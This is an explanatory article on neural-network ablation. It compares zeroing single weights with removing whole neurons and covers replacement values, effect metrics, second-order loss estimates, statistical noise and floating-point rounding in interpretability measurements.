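# Removing one weight or removing a whole neuron: what ablation shows at each level

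## What does removing one weight take away, and what does removing a neuron take away?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which training sets. A large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, has billions of them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of such a network contribute to its output. One of their basic methods is ablation, which means removing a part of the trained network, running the network again without retraining it, and measuring what changes. The idea comes from neuroscience. Neuroscientists damage neural tissue in a controlled way and observe how the damage affects the brain's performance on a task, as Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*.

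An ablation can remove anything from one weight to a whole layer, and researchers call the size of the removed part the ablation's granularity. The smallest ablation sets a single weight to zero. The next step up removes a neuron, which is a unit made of many weights. These two ablations differ in what they take out of the computation as well as in size.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, and so on. It multiplies each x_j by an incoming weight w_j, adds the products together with a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function f to the total:

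a = f(Σ w_j x_j + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice of f is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron also has outgoing weights u_i, and it adds u_i a to each coordinate i of the next vector. Other neurons add to the same coordinates.

In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, that next vector is the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes it as a running vector that every unit takes its input from and adds its output to. A final matrix then converts the vector into scores for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Because units only add to the stream, removing one takes its term out of the sum. Later layers then compute on the altered sum, so removing a unit from an early layer can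 affect all the layers after it.

We can compare the possible removals on a ReLU neuron with inputs (2, 1), incoming weights (0.5, 1), bias 0.5 and outgoing weights (2, −1). Its total before the ReLU is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

| What goes to zero | Activation | Added to coordinate 1 | Added to coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| The first incoming weight | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
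| The first outgoing weight | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| All incoming weights | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| The activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All outgoing weights | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing one incoming weight takes w_j x_j out of the neuron's sum. The neuron still adds a vector in the same direction as before, but longer or shorter, so each coordinate it feeds changes in proportion to the neuron's outgoing weight to that coordinate. The size of the change depends on the other inputs. If a ReLU neuron's sum is negative both with and without the missing term, its activation is zero either way and the ablation has no effect for that input.

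Zeroing one outgoing weight removes the neuron's contribution to a single output coordinate and leaves its activation unchanged. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) gives the layout for OLMo-1B, a small open language model. Its output matrices have 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, and the weight in row r and column c connects hidden unit c to output coordinate r. If that weight is set to zero, unit c still contributes to the other 2,047 coordinates.

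Zeroing all of a neuron's incoming weights leaves it with a constant output of f(b) on every input, so the neuron is fully removed only if f(b) is zero. Meyes and colleagues ablated units of a small digit classifier this way. They could treat it as full removal because they had trained the network without biases and the ReLU of zero is zero. In VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, they also had to set the biases to zero. With some activation functions, even that would not fully remove the neuron, because the logistic sigmoid, for example, gives 0.5 for an input of zero.

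Zeroing a neuron's activation removes its whole contribution, and zeroing all its outgoing weights has the same effect downstream. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write the operation as a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the activations before they reach the output matrix. A zero in entry j of the mask cancels row j of that matrix, which is column j in the OLMo layout. They apply the mask at every token position except the first, where activations are abnormally large and an ablation would mainly disturb the attention mechanism.

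### Gated neurons and convolutional channels

Most recent language models use a more complicated neuron than the one above. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models built on SwiGLU, a gated design. Gerstner and Schütze give its definition. Each neuron has two incoming weight vectors, a gate vector and a linear input vector (engineers call the second one "up"), and one output vector ("down"). Leaving out biases, the activation is a product of two totals:

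a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream, and Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs. Zeroing one up weight removes the term Swish(w_gate · x) w_in,j x_j from the activation, and this term is almost zero when the Swish factor is close to zero. Zeroing one gate weight changes the Swish factor instead. In a model without biases, zeroing either of the two incoming weight vectors makes the neuron's activation zero on every input, because one factor of the product is then zero.

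Gerstner and Schütze point out two further properties that affect how to interpret an ablation. First, a gated activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others, and zero is in the middle of its activation range. Second, flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of a single weight has no meaning apart from the weights around it.

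The number of weights per neuron follows from the width of the residual stream. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives a width of 4,096 for its smallest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters and is usually called Llama-7B. Each gated neuron in that model has 4,096 gate weights, 4,096 up weights and 4,096 down weights, or 12,288 in all. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) reports that its successor, Llama-2-7B, has the same width and 11,008 such neurons per layer, which makes about 135 million neuron weights in each layer. Ablating a neuron changes 12,288 of these weights at once, compared with one for a single-weight ablation.

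In convolutional networks, which mostly process images, a channel corresponds to a neuron. Each channel has one small grid of weights for every channel in the layer below. It slides these grids across the image and adds up the results, which gives a map of activations instead of a single number. With 3 × 3 grids and 64 channels below, a channel has 576 incoming weights. According to *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022), removing a channel requires setting to zero every grid that feeds it and any bias in the activation layer that follows, including the shift in batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations). If a bias remains, the channel can still output a constant, like f(b) in the simple neuron. Convolutional weights act at every location in the image, as transformer weights act at every token, so ablating even one weight removes it across the whole input.

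Researchers also remove units that don't correspond to individual weights or neurons, such as rank-one components (pieces of a weight matrix with one input direction and one output direction) and virtual weights (direct effects computed by multiplying matrices).

### What to put in the part's place

Ablation can replace a part's value with something other than zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual options for a part whose value on input x is A(x). Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random. None of these replacement values carries information about the current input, and Li and Janson call any method with this property a total ablation.

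The choice of replacement value matters because a replacement can do two kinds of harm. Li and Janson call them deletion, which is the loss of the information the part carried about the input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false or incoherent information. Suppose that a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11. It carries very little information about the input, so there is little to delete, but setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never received in training, and the output may suffer badly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero because an activation of zero has no special meaning. How much the choice affects results in practice is an empirical question.

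Mean ablation of a single weight needs a word of explanation, because a weight is a constant and has no average over data to speak of. What varies is its contribution w_j x_j. If μ_j is the average of x_j, mean ablation replaces w_j x_j by w_j μ_j, and the neuron becomes

a = f(Σ_{k≠j} w_k x_k + (b + w_j μ_j))

Mean ablation of a weight sets it to zero and adds its average contribution, w_jμ_j, to the bias. *STADE* (2025), a paper on pruning (removing weights to make a network smaller), formulates the problem this way and allows no compensation other than the bias update. The ablation then removes only w_j(x_j − μ_j), the part of the contribution that depends on the input. In the worked example, if the first input averages 2, mean ablation of its weight leaves the total unchanged, whereas zero ablation lowers it by 1.

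The same step works for a whole neuron. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) replaces a neuron's activation with its mean, multiplies the mean by the outgoing weights and adds the resulting constant vector to the next bias. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) had already reported that a unit with constant output can be removed this way without changing the network's output. Zero ablation of the same unit could hurt performance, and someone who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the unit was processing the input in an important way.

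### Measuring what changes

The most common measure of an ablation's effect is the change in loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at a position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) run a model on the same text twice, first intact and then with a single weight set to zero, and subtract the first average loss from the second. Li and Janson prefer to compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's predictions instead of the correct answers, which measures any change from the original behaviour, good or bad.

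The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also compares the two models' predictions. With P for the intact model's probabilities and Q for the ablated model's, it is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The average loss change can be zero even when the predictions differ, because increases at some positions can cancel decreases at others. For example, with two possible tokens at each position, ablation might raise the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.6 at one position and lower it from 0.6 to 0.5 at another. The average loss change is then exactly zero, while the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats at each position. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use KL divergence to find the positions where a weight matters and loss change to measure how much it matters overall.

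Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the top-scoring answer is correct, is easier to understand but much coarser. An ablation can remove most of the right answer's lead without changing accuracy, and a tiny further change can then flip the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such threshold measures can hide important parts, or attribute the whole effect to the part that happens to move the result across the threshold.

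Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model favours the right name, and a part that raises both names equally has no effect on it. The measure suits transformers because contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in the logits. They don't add up this way in probabilities, where the same addition of 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the logit difference so that 1 stands for the intact model's performance and 0 for its performance on a deliberately corrupted prompt.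 Damage that flattens all the scores also changes the logit difference, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual answers too.

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely informative

People use ablation results to argue that a part is necessary for a behaviour, that it is sufficient for it, or that it represents something. Only necessity follows at all directly. If removing the part breaks the behaviour, the network as it stands needed that part on the inputs tested, unless spoofing caused the failure.

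Testing sufficiency requires a different experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda describe activation patching, which copies a part's activations from one run of a model into another. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean run (noising) tests whether the part is necessary, while copying from the clean prompt into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, also pairs noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency. It lists zero ablation separately, as a way to measure the effect of removing a component when no contrasting prompt is available. Another way to test sufficiency is to keep a small set of parts and ablate the rest, which is how Li and Janson evaluate circuits (subnetworks that carry out a given task).

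Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both A and B, breaking either one stops it, but when both are broken, restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one does bring the behaviour back, and breaking only one has no effect. So a part may be able to produce the behaviour by itself even if ablating it alone changes nothing.

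Saying that a part of the network represents a property of the input means that the part's activity varies with that property. A neuron can carry information that the rest of the network ignores, and an ablation may harm the output for reasons unrelated to the property being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda give the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Ablating a part can spoil the answer "Rome" because the part helps identify the landmark, registers that the text is in English, or registers that the sentence states a fact.

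Liu and colleagues tested separately whether parts of a model carry information about stories and whether the model's predictions depend on those parts. They first looked for parts whose activity correlated with how story-like a text was, then ablated those parts as a group and checked whether the loss rose more on story-like texts. In GPT-2-Small, 2,534 neurons met the first criterion, and the loss increase from ablating them correlated with story-likeness at 0.84. Two attention heads (units that move information between token positions) also met the first criterion, but the correlation after ablating them was about zero. The heads carried the information, but the experiment found no evidence that the model's predictions on stories depended on it. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the neuron result is for all 2,534 neurons together, so it does not definitely show what any one of them contributes.

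Superposition makes the representation claim even harder to support. A network can store more features (properties of the input it tracks) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each feature is then spread over several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several features. Gerstner and Schütze report a middle position from earlier work, in which some features do correspond to a single neuron. Single weights are harder to interpret than neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite superposition as the reason individual weights in ordinary, dense models are, with rare exceptions, so hard to interpret. Removing a weight or neuron that several features share disturbs all of them at once, and an average loss change combines these disturbances into one number.

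## Why is the effect of one weight usually so much smaller than its neuron's?

A gated neuron in Llama-7B has 12,288 weights, so we would expect zeroing one of them to have a much smaller effect than removing the neuron. One weight's fraction of the neuron's effect can be thousands of times smaller than an equal share (1/12,288), or much larger, depending on how the weights' contributions combine and on what the researcher measures. Researchers usually estimate this fraction with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point.

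### The second-order estimate

Let L be the network's average loss and w one of its weights. The gradient g is the slope of L as w changes, and the curvature h is the rate at which that slope changes. Zeroing the weight moves it by −w, so the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −g w + ½ h w²

The formula leaves out terms in w³ and higher powers, which are small if w is small. If g is zero, only the second term remains, and a weight half as large has a quarter of the effect.

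Zeroing several weights together gives a longer expression:

ΔL ≈ −Σ g_i w_i + ½ Σ h_ii w_i² + Σ_{i<j} h_ij w_i w_j

Here h_ij measures how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j changes. These second derivatives form the Hessian matrix. The first two sums add up the single-weight effects. The last sum contains the cross terms, one for each pair of weights, which no single-weight ablation measures. A neuron with 12,288 weights has about 75 million such pairs. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) applies this expansion to whole neurons and keeps the cross terms between each neuron's weights.

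### Why the gradient is near zero on average

Training repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient g is zero for every weight, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. But g is an average over inputs, so it can be zero even when a small change to a weight would lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, by amounts that cancel.

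A weight that affects only one token's logit makes this easy to see. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, derive the exact loss change for this case. If the weight adds d to the logit of a token with probability p, removing the weight changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−d))), plus d if that token is the correct one.

Suppose d is 0.01, the model gives the token a probability p of 0.3, and the token comes next 30% of the time. Where it comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.0070 nats. Everywhere else, removal lowers the loss by about 0.0030 nats. Averaged over all positions, the loss rises by only 0.0000105 nats, because the first-order effects cancel and leave the second-order term, ½p(1 − p)d². A researcher who tested only the positions where the token comes next would measure an effect more than 600 times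 larger.

The same thing happens with any chosen behaviour or subset of the data. Training did not minimise the loss on that subset separately, so g need not be zero there, and −g w can be much larger than ½ h w². The −g w term can also be negative, in which case removing the weight improves the result. The slope of a logit difference between two chosen names is even less likely to be zero, because training did not optimise that difference at all.

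Real networks aren't exactly at a minimum of the training loss. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) keeps the gradient term in its estimates because researchers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. In the small transformer that Turner and colleagues studied, the training loss was still falling when training ended. *LLM-Pruner* (2023), a method for removing groups of weights from language models, also keeps the gradient term, but does so because its test examples don't come from the model's original training data.

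KL divergence has no first-order term on any input, because it is at its minimum when the predictions are unchanged. In the example above, the KL divergence is about 0.00001 nats at every position, whichever token comes next. Researchers trying to detect a single weight's part in one behaviour will usually measure a larger effect with the loss or logit difference on that behaviour than with KL divergence.

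### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

The second-order estimate comes from early work on making networks smaller. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla looked for parameters that a digit-recognition network could do without. Deleting each parameter in turn and remeasuring the loss would have taken too long, so they computed a "saliency" of ½ h w² for each one and deleted the parameters with the lowest values.

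The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, so the gradient is zero, and that the loss is close to quadratic, so higher-order terms are negligible. It also assumes that the cross terms are zero, so deleting several parameters raises the loss by the sum of their separate effects. This last assumption made the calculation practical, because the full Hessian of a network with 2,600 parameters has about 6.5 million entries.

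Le Cun and colleagues compared the loss increase predicted by summing saliencies with the actual increase as they deleted more parameters. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the network, and then separated. The researchers attributed the separation to cross terms, which grew disproportionately important as deletions accumulated, and to higher-order terms, which mattered more once the deletions reached the larger weights. This early agreement doesn't carry over to removing a neuron. The first 800 parameters were the least important in the network, while a neuron's weights include important ones, and its incoming weights all feed the same sum.

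Optimal Brain Surgeon keeps the cross terms. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), reported that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined, with many cross terms as large as the diagonal ones. They also let the remaining weights change to make up for the deleted one, without further training. Their saliency for weight q is

w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

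where [H⁻¹]_qq is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. They tested the method on a nine-weight network trained on XOR, a task whose answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Starting from different initial weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a dispensable weight every time. Optimal Brain Damage and deletion of the smallest weight sometimes removed one that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage.

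A two-weight example shows how removing weights separately differs from removing them together. Suppose both weights equal 1, and the loss has a curvature of 1 for each weight and a cross derivative of 0.9. Zeroing either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, for a total of 1.0 across the two separate removals. Zeroing both together raises it by 1.9, because the cross term adds 0.9. If one weight is −1 instead, the separate effects still total 1.0, but the cross term subtracts 0.9, so zeroing both raises the loss by only 0.1.

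Optimal Brain Surgeon gives the first weight a saliency of 0.095 rather than 0.5 because it raises the second weight from 1 to 1.9 to compensate. That is the right number for shrinking a network. An ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, so the second-order change in loss from zeroing a single weight is exactly ½ h w², whatever the cross terms are. Optimal Brain Damage ignores the cross terms, which doesn't affect its estimate for one weight but causes an error when someone adds the estimates for several weights.

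Researchers still use the estimate on language models. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same ½ h w² for a single weight and drops the gradient on the grounds that training has nearly converged. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) lists both older methods among the sources of current importance estimates. It also cites evidence that a pruned model's performance can vary substantially with the text used to compute those estimates.

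### A neuron with 4,096 inputs

We can now estimate the gap for one neuron. Let c = w x be one incoming weight's contribution to the neuron's total. Le Cun and colleagues show that, for a single input pattern, the curvature for such a weight is h = k x², where k is the curvature of the loss with respect to the neuron's total. The cost of zeroing the weight is then ½ k c². By the same reasoning the cross term between two incoming weights is k c_i c_j, and zeroing all n of them costs

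½ k (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)²

Each incoming vector of a Llama-7B neuron has 4,096 weights, so n = 4,096. We assume that all contributions have the same typical size s, that k is constant, and that the first-order terms average to zero.

If the 4,096 contributions are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, they partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of √4,096 × s = 64s. Removing one contribution typically shifts the total by 1/64 of its standard deviation, or about 1.6%. The average increase in loss is ½ k s² for removing one weight and ½ k × 4,096 s² for removing all of them, so a single removal has 1/4,096 of the effect. The cross terms average to zero because the product of two independent contributions with mean zero also has mean zero. The average increases from single removals therefore add up to the average increase from removing all the weights.

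If all 4,096 contributions push in the same direction, they total 4,096s. Removing one still has an effect of ½ k s², but removing all of them has an effect of ½ k × 4,096² s², which is 16,777,216 times as large. The 4,096 individual effects add up to only 1/4,096 of the effect of removing all the contributions together, and the cross terms account for the rest.

Contributions in a real neuron will usually fall between these cases. The table gives average effects in units of ½ k s², including a case where every pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.01.

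| How the 4,096 contributions relate | Removing one | Removing all | Sum of single costs, as a share of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, mean zero | 1 | 4,096 | 100% |
| Mean zero, every pair correlated at 0.01 | 1 | about 171,800 | 2.4% |
| All equal | 1 | 16,777,216 | 0.02% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in a plot of two contributions, yet with it the cross terms account for almost 98% of the neuron's effect. Because there are so many pairs, a correlation of about 0.0002 is enough for the cross terms to equal all the single-weight effects combined. The sum of single-weight effects is therefore a poor estimate of a neuron's effect unless there is reason to think the cross terms cancel. The cross terms can also be negative. If half of the contributions are +s and half are −s, removing all of them leaves the total unchanged, although removing any one of them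 changes it.

If the outcome is instead linear in the contributions, the single effects add up exactly to the effect of removing everything, however correlated the contributions are, because there is no curvature and there are no cross terms. The direct effect of a last-layer neuron on a logit difference is close to linear if we hold the final rescaling of the residual stream fixed. It is the sum of the amounts that the neuron's outgoing weights add to the difference. With 4,096 equal contributions of the same sign, one weight has 1/4,096 of the whole effect instead of one part in 17 million. With contributions of 3, 2 and −4, the whole effect is 1, so each single effect is larger in size than the whole.

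Dividing a network's total loss reduction evenly among its weights gives another rough idea of scale. Turner and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so random guessing would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model reaches 3.38. The improvement of 4.94 nats averages about 0.000000015 nats for each of the model's 331 million virtual weights, or about 0.0000017 nats for each of its roughly 2.9 million stored parameters. These averages don't predict what an ablation would measure, because the cross terms mean that removal effects need not add up to the total improvement.

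### Where the expansion fails

The expansion uses only the slope and curvature at the weight's current value, so it can miss what happens further away. Suppose a weight lowers a single logit, that of a wrong token with probability 0.001, by 10. The second-order estimate is that removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.06 nats. The exact formula gives a rise of about 3.1 nats, because the token becomes the model's most probable answer, or close to it. For a few weights in large language models, the effect on the whole output is far larger than this estimate would suggest.

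Saturated activation functions cause a similar error. The logistic sigmoid is almost flat for large inputs. At a total input of 10, its output is 0.99995, and if a single contribution accounts for all 10, removing it lowers the output to 0.5. An estimate based on the slope and curvature at 10 would put the output at about 0.997.

An activation function with a threshold can make the estimate exactly zero when the true effect is not. If a ReLU neuron has a total of −0.1, its output, slope and curvature are all zero. Removing a contribution of −0.5 raises the total to 0.4 and turns the neuron on, but the expansion predicts no change. The estimate can also be too large near the threshold. If the total is 0.1 and the contribution is 0.5, the linear estimate is a drop of 0.5, but the output can only fall by 0.1. Turner and colleagues met this problem with units whose activation stays at zero until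 the total passes a threshold. They recomputed the activation without the contribution instead of using the slope, which captured neurons turning on as well as off.

These errors are usually smaller for one weight than for a neuron. In the example with 4,096 independent contributions, if the total is normally distributed and there is no bias, removing one contribution takes the total across zero on about 0.5% of inputs. Removing all the contributions shifts the total about 64 times as far, so the neglected cubic term becomes about 64 times larger relative to the quadratic term. A formula that works well for single weights may therefore be inaccurate for the whole neuron, even if it includes every cross term.

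Step size affected the results when Laurent and colleagues pruned image classifiers. They preserved the loss much better when they removed weights in many small stages, up to 140, and recomputed their estimates at each stage. When they used Optimal Brain Damage to remove all the chosen weights in one step, with no penalty for large changes, the loss diverged with all five random seeds.

### Comparisons within one network

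The most direct test would be to zero each of a neuron's weights separately, then remove the whole neuron, and compare the changes in loss on the same data. The pruning and interpretability literature seems to contain no such experiment on an ordinary network, so the estimate of the gap's size depends on the derivation above.

The closest evidence comes from Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. They removed channels one at a time from trained image classifiers, measured the change in loss, and checked how well estimates that need less computation ranked the channels. One estimate sums (g w)² over a channel's incoming weights, where w is a weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Another sums the g w terms first and then squares the total, which adds products of different weights' terms. They computed the second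 estimate with a "gate", a multiplier fixed at 1 that scales the channel's output. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate combines the contributions of all the weights before it.

In ResNet-101, a large image classifier, the summed single-weight estimate had a rank correlation of 0.874 with the measured channel effects across all layers, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The gate estimate, which is a group estimate, reached 0.965. Within individual layers, the correlations averaged 0.740 and 0.870, respectively. In DenseNet-201, another image classifier, the correlations across all layers were 0.817 and 0.932. Single-weight estimates therefore help identify which channels matter, but the gate estimate ranks them more accurately.

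But the comparison doesn't isolate the cross terms. The single-weight effects are estimated rather than measured by ablation, and a rank correlation doesn't measure how much smaller they are than the channel's effect. The best gate was also after batch normalisation, so it included that layer's scale and shift as well as the convolutional weights. In the smaller ResNet-18, moving the gate from after batch normalisation to before it cut the correlation for the first convolution in each block from 0.955 to 0.275.

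Batch normalisation probably explains this, because it cancels any change in the overall scale of its input. Multiplying all of a channel's incoming weights by 1.01 leaves the normalised output almost unchanged, so the g w terms add up to nearly zero. The individual terms need not be zero, and setting all the weights to zero still removes the channel's signal. Here neither the single-weight slopes nor their sum predicts how much removing the channel will harm performance.

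Channels also interact. *OrthoReg* (2020) criticises pruning methods that add up the importance of separate channels, because channels in the same layer are often highly correlated. Molchanov and colleagues found that a channel's estimated contribution changed as they removed others, which would not happen if the effects of separate channels simply added up. In their experiments, a ranking computed once at the start performed clearly worse than one they updated during pruning.

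The derivation predicts a much smaller gap in networks with few connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds to numbers in a transformer trained to have mostly zero weights. The neuron has only nine nonzero input weights. If their contributions were equal in size, removing one weight would have 1/9 the effect of removing all nine when the contributions are independent, and 1/81 when they all act in the same direction. Such a network would be a good place to run the missing experiment, because both ablations could have effects large enough to measure.

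## How can a single-weight effect be told apart from noise?

Zeroing one weight of a large network can change the average loss by far less than 10⁻⁶ nats. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the noise floor at 10⁻⁶ nats for their measurements of stored weights in four small transformers. A researcher who measures a change this small has to rule out rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic and the possibility that the test texts happen to favour one version of the model.

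### The same tokens with and without the weight

Researchers run the intact and ablated models on the same tokens because loss varies widely from token to token. It may be almost zero for the last word of a common phrase and 10 nats for an unexpected surname. If the models ran on different texts, the difference in average loss would mostly come from differences between the texts.

Let d_i be the ablated model's loss at token i minus the intact model's loss. The estimated effect is the average of d_i over N tokens, and its standard error is

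SE = s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the d_i. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why pairing helps. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of two models' separate averages, and r is the correlation between their scores, then

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B)

Two models that differ in one weight have almost identical losses, so r is almost 1 and nearly all the variation cancels.

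Suppose that removing a weight raises the average loss by 10⁻⁷ nats and that s is 10⁻⁴. Excluding zero from the interval then takes (1.96 × 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁷)², or about 3.8 million independent tokens. That gives only an even chance of success, because the estimate falls below the true effect half the time. An 80% chance takes about 7.8 million tokens. Without pairing, even a 50% chance takes about 7 quadrillion tokens for each model if the losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats. Halving the effect quadruples all these token counts.

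Loss on a fixed text avoids one source of noise that affects scores based on generated answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers. Loss has no prediction noise because it is computed directly from the model's probabilities. Accuracy on a short test is too imprecise to reliably detect a single-weight effect. With 164 questions and an accuracy of 50%, its standard error is about 4 percentage points.

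The spread of 10⁻⁴ assumed in the example is probably too low for many weights. Suppose a weight adds a small amount d to the logit of a token with probability p. To second order, removing the weight raises the average loss by ½p(1 − p)d², and the changes at individual tokens have a variance of p(1 − p)d², which is twice the average effect. The same relation holds for any small change to a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies, even if the change affects only some tokens. Detecting an average effect of m nats therefore takes about 7.7/m tokens, or 77 million tokens for an effect of 10⁻⁷ nats. Repeating that for each of Llama-7B's 6.7 billion parameters would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ token evaluations.

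All these figures assume that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. If a weight matters in Python code, removing it will probably have similar effects throughout a Python file. Suppose every document has 1,000 tokens and the d_i of any two tokens in it have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the average is then 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, times as large, so the number of tokens needed rises from 3.8 million to 42 million. Miller's formula for this correction includes the product of deviations for every pair of items from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

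*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. The equivalent for a weight ablation is to resample whole documents.

### Testing many weights at once

If a million weights have no effect on average, about 50,000 of their 95% intervals will still exclude zero. About half of these weights will look useful and half harmful. Because the researcher tests all the weights on the same texts, the errors are correlated, so the number of false positives in a single run may be far above or below 50,000.

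The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. For a million weights, an estimate then has to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and the example above requires 30 million independent tokens instead of 3.8 million. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the weights that pass.

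Selection also exaggerates the estimated effects of the weights that pass. If the true effect and the standard error are both 10⁻⁷ nats, only estimates above 1.96 × 10⁻⁷ in magnitude pass, so every passing estimate with the right sign is at least 1.96 times the true effect. Measuring again on new text corrects this if the researcher reports only the new estimate.

### Rounding error

Language models often run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that stores numbers with few digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 rounds to 1, while the 32-bit format FP32 stores it with an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

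Rounding can erase a small contribution completely in such a format. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 again. If a weight's contribution is lost this way, ablating the weight has no effect for that input, although it would have one in exact arithmetic. Many processors keep running totals at higher precision, but the contribution can still disappear when they round the result.

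These formats also limit the precision of the loss. Around 3 nats, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart and neighbouring BF16 numbers about 0.016 apart. Subtracting two average losses stored in FP32 therefore cannot reliably reveal a change of 10⁻⁷ nats. It is safer to use 64-bit arithmetic both to calculate the losses from the logits and to average their differences.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In practice the order often depends on batch size, the number of texts that the model processes together. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the way graphics processors split up their sums depends on the size of the input, which affects matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation. The same text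 can therefore get slightly different results depending on what else is in its batch. Repeating a computation doesn't by itself change the result. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got the same result to the last bit.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how far activations move when only the batch size changes. In BF16, the median shift was 1.3% of the activation vector's length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% in Qwen3-8B and 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. In FP16, which has three more bits of precision than BF16, the shift was about an eighth as large in the two models that could run in it. In FP32, almost all the Llama and Qwen activations at the end of the prompt were identical across batch sizes, and Gemma's moved by about 5 parts in 10 million.

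Removing one of 4,096 independent contributions shifts a single neuron's total by about 1.6% of its standard deviation. In BF16, changing the batch size can disturb the whole residual stream by a similar percentage, so rounding noise can be far larger than the effect of the ablation.

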